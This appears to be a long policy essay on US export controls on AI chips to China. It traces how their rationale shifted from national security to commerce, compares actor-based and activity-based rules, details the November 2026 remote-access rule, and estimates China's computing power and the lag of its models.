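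The purpose of the lead is harder to reconcile with the foundation's hopes. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI. He compares them to the British and French, who invented the tank but used it less well than the Germans. Sastry and colleagues had wanted governments to spend such time on defences against dangerous AI.

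The officials did consider catastrophic risk. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, Sullivan sorts AI's risks and opportunities into four kinds, one of which is existential. But the administration dealt with that kind of risk through other channels, such as Executive Order 14110 at home and talks with Beijing. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of relations with China also treats export controls and AI safety separately, the first in a chapter on technology competition and the second in a chapter on "The Struggle for Guardrails".

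### Would it have happened anyway?

A simpler explanation is that the United States was already using chip controls against China and would have extended them to AI chips sooner or later. In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, mainly over its dealings with Iran. A year later it widened the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC and other foreign chipmakers from making chips that Huawei had designed. It also pressed the Dutch to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper praises the Dutch decision not to renew an export licence for one of these machines. None of these measures required a theory of advanced AI, and Sullivan himself credits the Trump administration with pioneering the method.

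Other analysts arrived at similar policies out of concern about industrial rivalry. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) called for a new approach to exports of high-end technology in response to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had also published Danzig's warning about superiority. Buchanan says that people could likewise support the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking, without believing in very powerful AI.

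Others were sceptical. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* predicted that the United States would fail to keep China from making basic chips, as it had failed with Japan and Korea, and that Beijing would never let Huawei collapse. It also argued that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

The Huawei measures explain where the tools came from and why both parties in Congress were ready for more, but not why the government applied those tools to data-centre AI chips for an entire country in October 2022. Officials had accused Huawei of particular offences, whereas most of Nvidia's Chinese customers had committed none, and few people outside the field thought of Nvidia as a strategic asset. ChatGPT came out the month after the rule and would probably have pushed any administration towards something similar within a year or two. So the CSET network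 was probably responsible for the date and for the choice of compute as the target, but it would be a stretch to say that it created the conflict with China.

The network's link to catastrophic risk is also weaker than the $55 million suggests. Open Philanthropy paid for expertise and for people officials would trust. It got both, but the experts then used their knowledge and that trust for a purpose the foundation had been wary of. Still, many people who fear AI accidents also think an American lead makes accidents less likely, and an official who believes that can pursue both safety and an American lead with one rule. But if officials write only one of those aims into the rule, their successors inherit only that aim.

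### The reasons, decision by decision

| Decision | What changed | Main reasons officials gave | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for much chipmaking equipment | Weapons, military planning, human-rights abuses | National security |
| October 2023 | Density test, lower thresholds, more countries | Military uses of AI, surveillance | National security |
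| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, 140 names on the Entity List | Slowing Chinese AI that could change warfare; holding back China's own chip industry | National security |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers | National security |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, for 15% of the revenue | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | Commercial |
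| December 2025–January 2026 | H200-class chips considered case by case, for a 25% charge | Jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, with security conditions | Mostly commercial |

The October 2023 rule was largely meant to close a gap in the 2022 rule, which required a licence only for chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections on its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the connection test and introduced one for performance density, which Buchanan wishes it had used from the start. BIS justified the change by citing military decision-making, electronic warfare and facial recognition. In June 2023, Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) had reported a broader aim, that the administration meant to keep Chinese AI firms "behind the curve".

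By December 2024 BIS was saying something close to this itself. It said its new rule was meant to slow China's development of advanced AI that might change the future of warfare and to impair China's efforts to build its own chip industry. The second aim had been the whole point of the 2020 papers, but Khan and Flynn had expected continued chip sales to help achieve it. Now the United States was denying China the chips as well, which gave Chinese chipmakers the captive market that Khan and Flynn had wanted to avoid.

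Even then, the policy took American companies' sales into account. Soderling's *The complete saga of U.S./China semiconductor export controls ping pong* relays a CSIS account in which one purpose of the December rule was to soften the blow to American firms by letting them keep selling less advanced chips, so the H20 stayed legal. At this stage the commercial rationale only helped decide which chips to restrict. Meanwhile, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the Biden administration planned to cap chip sales to many countries, on the view that the best Chinese chips were about five years behind. The plan became the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned in May.

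### The H20: from danger to revenue

The US government tightened its controls early in President Trump's second term. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in Chinese supercomputers.

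Three months later the White House reversed its decision. CSET (2025) attributed the reversal to intensive lobbying by Nvidia in a September newsletter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a different reason on television, saying the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain chips in China. Gordon (2025) concluded in the *Fortune* article *U.S.-China chip war* that the deal had redefined American export-control policy.

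The deal is hard to defend on national-security grounds. If the H20 helped the Chinese military in April, it still did in August, and paying the US Treasury 15% of the revenue did not change that. If the chip was harmless, the government had no reason to stop the sales. Congress had also barred BIS from charging fees for licence applications, presumably to stop officials from trading security for money.

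The commercial rationale is a better defence of the deal. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese firms keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei earns less and improves more slowly, and Nvidia has more to spend on research. Khan and Flynn recommended something quite close to this in 2020, but they paired chip sales with a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment and strict controls to keep chips from the military. The White House called for tighter equipment controls in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but according to Buchanan, the administration hadn't acted on this by the end of the year.

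Some of the sharpest opposition came from Republicans. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter to Lutnick in which security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep". The same article takes the change as a hint that the administration had a new theory of competition with China. A former official who had served under both presidents told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that this was first and foremost "a transactional environment". On that view, the change reflected Trump's liking for deals and the access that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to him, rather than any theory. When a reporter asked Trump on 11 August whether Nvidia might also sell China a weaker version of its newest chip, he replied that he thought Huang was coming to see him about it.

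### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. He said this would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that national security would remain strong. This was a far bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 Nvidia's second-best chip and said China did not plan to make anything as good for two years. The speaker summarized the administration's thesis as the idea that what is good for American companies is good for American security.

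BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips to China, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data in and out of memory) was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump had said he would hold back, do not qualify.

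The conditions on selling the chips to China reflect different rationales. Sellers have to show that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips, and the computing power they send to China in any given product can't exceed half of what they sell in the United States. Buyers have to show that they have security procedures, and sales to the military remain prohibited. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, they enter the United States for the test, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The volume limit follows from the national-security rationale and the tariff from the commercial one. A safety advocate would also have asked what the buyers intend to train.

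Sullivan said he would never have allowed the sale. He told The Wire China that the main obstacle to Chinese AI was a shortage of compute, and that the United States was now "solving China's problem for it". He had assumed that Trump would keep the controls, because Trump had started them.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the best case against strict controls. It argues that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that if it doesn't, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the largest chip market in the world. This is right about the argument from a growing lead, which depends on early breakthroughs, but less convincing against the military argument, since an army can use an H200 to sift intelligence or run an existing model. The article also relied on evidence that AI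 progress had levelled off, which hasn't held up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The commercial rationale became dominant in stages. Before 2025, commercial concerns limited how far the controls went. In July 2025 they became the reason for a decision, and in January 2026 BIS built them into the licensing policy. The national-security rationale still applied to the ban on Blackwell sales and the November 2026 rule on remote access. The shift affected the safety rationale much less, because BIS had never made safety a leading reason for any of its rules on chips for China.

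## Do the rules restrict who someone is or what they do with chips?

The rules mostly depend on who someone is. Under American export rules, whether a company needs a licence to get AI chips depends largely on where it is and where its parent company has its headquarters. These are actor-based controls. An activity-based control depends on what people do with the chips, such as whether they carry out a training run above a certain size. Similarly, a ban on selling alcohol to anyone under 18 is actor-based, while a drink-driving limit is activity-based because it applies to every driver.

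An activity-based rule fits better when the danger comes from what an AI system can do, and an actor-based rule fits better when the danger comes from a hostile government. Many rules mix the two, including the one BIS issued in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad.

### Rules about training runs

The purest American example of a rule based on what someone does with chips was section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the government what it was training or planning to train, how it protected the work from intruders, who held the model's weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to get it to do harm. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.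 Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

None of these tests depended on nationality. But President Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over American industry, so a developer in Hangzhou did not have to report anything. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

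The European Union adopted a similar test in its AI Act in 2024. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously harm the European market as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, look for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers risky. Since August 2025, these duties have applied to any company that offers such a model in the EU, so Chinese and French developers face the same rule. A company that trains a model outside Europe and keeps it there would normally not be covered.

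Both rules were mild. Neither required a developer to get permission before it started training.

### Rules about places and owners

A rule based only on destination is easy to evade, because a Chinese company can open an office in Oslo. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by adding a headquarters test. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework in 2025, it was unclear whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed in 2026 that it did. The test predates the framework and covers every destination outside the United States (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

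The November 2026 rule combined the two ideas for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS thinks smugglers are unusually likely to divert chips from these countries, so it now requires a licence to send advanced chips there. But it exempts users with an American headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports the sales every month. If an American company and a Malaysian company ordered the same servers for neighbouring buildings in Malaysia, only the Malaysian company would need a licence.

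Actor-based lists can also affect companies from friendly countries. The November rule tightened the checks that chip factories make on the designers they manufacture for, and some of those checks depend on where the designer is headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers can't qualify for one of the two accepted categories, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

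Because these rules single out a country's companies, governments can bargain over them. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends its restrictions on listed companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by those companies. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade agreement with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The trade deal presumably did not make the subsidiaries any less risky.

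### Rules that mix the two

In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed making American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify the identity of their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to a January 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks and Biden's order on AI. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could help train large AI models for malicious hacking. Resellers would have had the same duty, and breaking the rules would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

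The identity checks in Commerce's proposed cloud rule were actor-based, although they treated a French start-up and a Chinese one alike. The reports were partly activity-based, since they covered foreign customers who trained large models but not those who rented the same chips to forecast the weather. The rule would have let the government learn who was training large models on American machines, but it would not have stopped anyone. Commerce never finished it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and one of the two orders behind it is no longer in force.

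The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from January 2025, mixed the tests in another way. It limited chips by country and also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models. The amount of computing used in training determined which weights were covered, and the recipient's location determined who could have them. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed both parts.

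In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew an even broader draft rule that would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

| Rule | Who or where | What they do | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Companies under American jurisdiction | Train above 10^26 operations, or own a very large cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
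| EU AI Act (2024) | Anyone offering the model in the EU | Train above 10^25 operations | In force |
| Headquarters test (2023) | Companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Get advanced chips for any purpose | In force |
| Cloud customer checks (proposed 2024) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Rent computing, with extra reports on large AI training | Never finished |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Limits by country | Get chips, or the weights of advanced closed models | Never enforced, now rescinded |
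| Five-country licence (2026) | Users in five countries, unless American-owned | Get advanced chips for any purpose | In force |
| Data-centre control (2026) | Companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Rent more than a set amount of computing, except for recommendations | In force |

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent but did not expressly cover chips that the entity only rented.

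The government's response was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order on the name.)

The new rule applies to deliveries of chips to data centres anywhere outside the United States. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the relevant chips) to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. National Law Review uses a figure of 15,832 TPP for an H100, so 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight, would exceed the limit. Suppose that a Norwegian company with no foreign owners runs a data centre near Bergen with 2,000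 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese software company. Those 500 chips come to about 7.9 million, so Nvidia can keep selling to the operator without a licence.

If the Chinese company rents another 300, its total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence too, although no chip has moved. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, and it holds whoever has the chips responsible, even if somebody else imported them. Data centres that were already over the threshold must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that an application alone won't be enough.

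It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to restrict remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). Export law covers things that cross borders and the people who receive them, so BIS tends towards actor-based rules even when officials are worried about an activity.

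The Norwegian operator can't get round the threshold by dividing the Chinese company's chips between two of its sites. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would apparently stay under the threshold at every one. It could hardly train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but it could run a great many copies of a finished model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together chips that separate Chinese customers rent.

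The headquarters test also applies to a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to it. A French AI company with a Chinese client could therefore cause trouble for the operator in Bergen, and it isn't obvious how much of the French company's computing would count towards the 12 million.

BIS also now says that its 2023 rule always covered rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. This older rule has no 12-million threshold. If the Norwegian company had a second, unconnected site with 100 H100s and the Chinese company rented 60, the 2023 rule would cover the rental even though it is less than a tenth of the new threshold. BIS encourages companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

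To apply these tests, the seller has to learn about its customer's customers. BIS expects Nvidia or its distributor to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its users, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Checking control is meant to stop companies from escaping the rules through spin-offs. If the data centre won't or can't provide this evidence, BIS presumes the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

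Only one part of the rule depends directly on what the customer does. BIS requires no licence for computing that customers use solely for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and social media do. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software, and the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by saying that operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. The exemption will also be hard to enforce, because the same chip can rank videos and train a chatbot, and BIS would have to rely on the operator to notice a change in use.

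When an operator or seller applies for a licence, BIS decides case by case, but it presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China. Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't said what it will consider. BIS could ask what the chips are for, and approve a drug company's request on condition that the company reports large training runs. It could also decide entirely on the customer's connections.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

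BIS says it chose the rule's level of computing because somebody could use that much to train or run advanced models, which might then help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The amount of training it allows can be worked out from an H100's rounded TPP of 16,000:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.
- Each chip does about 10^15 operations a second at peak, so 750 of them do 7.5 × 10^17.
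- If they average 40% of peak speed, they do 3 × 10^17 operations a second.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about one forty-third of 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach that threshold, and after one year they would still be slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

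Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak performance. An American company can do this in Texas without a licence from BIS, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports. A German company could also do it in Norway without a licence, since neither country is on BIS's lists. A Chinese company needs a licence even for enough chips to do about 2% of that run.

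Still, 750 chips could have finished the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and said the run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. An army could also use 750 chips to run existing models. The low threshold makes sense if BIS wants to limit what Chinese companies can do, but it would be a strange way to prevent reckless training, because it restricts the smaller run and leaves the larger one unrestricted.

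The rule doesn't cover chips rented inside the United States, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence for 800 H100s in Norway but not, under this rule, for 5,000 in Virginia, although other restrictions could apply there. The 2024 cloud proposal would have partly filled this gap by requiring the cloud company in Virginia to check who the customer was.

### What each kind of rule misses

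Actor-based rules are easier to enforce than activity-based ones. A seller can look up a company's headquarters before shipping anything, and BIS can punish a seller who doesn't check. Under an activity-based rule, officials need honest reports or access to the data centre for as long as the chips work. But this advantage shrinks when the customer rents chips instead of buying them. Once the operator in Bergen has to know who its customers' clients are and whether they receive AI models, it collects much of the information that an activity-based rule would require.

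The better argument for actor-based rules is that intentions matter and can't be inferred from how much compute someone uses. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so American officials have some reason to see any large Chinese company as a possible supplier to the state. Training-compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve, whereas companies rarely move their headquarters.

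Actor-based rules do nothing about dangerous people who aren't on a list. Country Group D:5 lists countries under US arms embargoes, so it includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, where nobody is close to building a frontier model, and leaves out most of the countries where somebody might. A cult with a registered company in Germany could rent 10,000 chips in Norway more easily than a Chinese cancer institute could rent 800. Actor-based rules also give companies no reason to behave better, because a Chinese developer with excellent safety tests faces the same restriction as a careless one.

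An activity-based rule can reach both of them, as well as the careless developer in California. It can also be reciprocal, since the United States and China could both accept the same limit on training runs. The headquarters test can't be reciprocal in this way. China could deny something valuable to American-owned companies, but that would be retaliation and wouldn't make either country safer from an accident.

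The weaknesses of activity-based rules are mostly practical. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger, because a narrow system such as AlphaFold 2 can be very capable after far fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. A dishonest company could report one large run as several small ones. Each government can impose such a rule only on companies within its reach.

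A government could use both kinds of rule, requiring reports from everyone whose training runs exceed a certain size and setting tighter limits on users it has particular reason to fear. The United States did something close to this between October 2023 and January 2025, when Biden's reporting order applied at home and the headquarters test applied abroad. Since then it has expanded the headquarters test but has not replaced the federal reporting duty.

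## How far have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The American controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by months rather than years. China has far less computing power than the United States, by one estimate about a sixteenth as much, yet its best models are only about half a year behind. Part of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have much more money to spend on chips. The national-security case for the controls depends on them keeping China behind, and so does any hope of using an American lead to make AI safer.

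### Where China's computing power comes from

Chinese developers get computing power by buying legally sold foreign chips, chips made in China and smuggled chips, and by renting chips in data centres abroad. No government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the total from sales figures, court records and news reports. They usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

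The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), in which Aqib Zakaria estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much computing China needs to train and run its models and got almost the same number, but they claim only to be right within an order of magnitude.

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. They came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents by April 2026, nearly half from 1.5 million H20s. Few further purchases seem to have followed. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026), ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in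 Southeast Asia, but BIS returned all the applications without action.

Chinese manufacturers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents by April, more than three quarters of them from Huawei. In a report updated in September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI based this figure on how much memory Huawei could obtain, because a memory shortage limits its production. Some of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

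Smuggling is harder to estimate, so Isabel Juniewicz used two methods in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). She first took the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. She guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave about 530,000. Her second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. Her combined estimate is 660,000.

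Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. A single new indictment can therefore change the estimates a lot. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Other evidence confirms that smuggling takes place but doesn't narrow the range much. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny number, but most of the buyers had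 ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

Rented computing is the most uncertain of the four. In April ChinaTalk estimated it at about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's total. ChinaTalk added up the foreign data centres that Chinese companies are thought to use and allowed for others that nobody has found. In November, using a new model, it estimated about 1.2 million, roughly a fifth of a larger total.

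IFP forecasts that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports these shares from Nikkei Asia without a range. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, gives the underlying amounts as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. IFP made the forecast before BIS issued its November rule on remote access, so the 2027 figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen without that rule.

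| Source of computing | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range | Who estimated it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 by April 2026 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk, from sellers' figures |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 by April 2026 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk, from makers' figures |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI, from alleged cases and dealers' sales |
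| Rented chips | 1.2 million in November 2026 | 600,000 to 1.8 million in the April count | ChinaTalk, from a model of China's computing supply |

### Which chips train the best models

Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster, and the largest available to Chinese companies are often abroad. When ChinaTalk counted only computing that could train the most advanced models, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled.

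During training, chips mostly have to communicate with each other, and they are all in the same building. The suggestion in ChinaTalk's April article that delays in sending data to and from China would rule out large-scale training in Southeast Asia is therefore unconvincing.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total chip count is a poor measure, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time. The largest American sites are now much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate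 in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

### How far behind are the models?

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

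The Epoch AI figure covers open models from any country and leaves out closed Chinese models. The British finding covers two models and one kind of skill. Both compare models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released. Neither estimate measures how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends directly on chips. An army or an economy with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power would get much less work out of it.

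Test scores can also make a model look better than it is. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked highly on public leaderboards, but a joint American and British assessment found its cyber skills well below those of the newest American models (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has not closed steadily. Heffernan reports that on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025, but the leading Chinese model was 39 points behind in March 2026. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing China as "catching up" over the past year, even though tests consistently showed Chinese models behind.

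### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

A compute gap of 16 to 1 sounds enormous, but leading developers increase their computing so fast that it amounts to a fairly short delay. Suppose that American developers multiply their effective compute, meaning chips and better algorithms together, by g each year. A rival with 1/R as much effective compute is then behind by:

months behind = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

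According to Heffernan, IFP calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. That is consistent with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the observed gap of six and a half months corresponds to only a 4-to-1 advantage, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as if they had four times the compute they really have.

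The ratio of 16 is uncertain. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including chips made there. That ratio is about 7 to 1, which would correspond to about nine months in the same formula. Raw chip counts can be misleading. CSIS projected 14.3 million American AI chips against 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, but its count understates China's position by leaving out smuggled and rented chips, and overstates it by treating slow and fast chips as equal.

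Efficiency explains part of the difference. Chinese engineers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, and a developer who is behind can skip experiments that others have shown to fail. Chinese companies also learn from each other, because most of them publish their models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen and credits this openness with keeping Chinese laboratories near the frontier despite their shortage of chips.

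Another part comes from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Heffernan reports that, in IFP's analysis, distillation recovers about half of the 13-month lead.

Anthropic goes further and claims that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation that it calls illicit. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation because it sells models that others distil and campaigns for tighter controls. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese laboratories' progress. The compute estimates partly support his view, since Chinese developers with over a million rented chips can do a lot of original training.

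Distillation would also explain why the gap has stayed at several months. A developer who copies a model can't easily surpass it, but can follow it closely as long as it remains available. If this explanation is right, tighter limits on chips alone would widen the gap less than expected from the compute figures.

Still, compute shortages were holding back several of China's leading AI companies, according to *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article by a writer who visited them. The article cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

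### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics of the controls warn, as Khan and Flynn did in 2020, that a ban on chips would give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Developers who have to switch to Huawei can also report faults in its less mature software, helping Huawei improve it.

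Huawei's growth supports this argument. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

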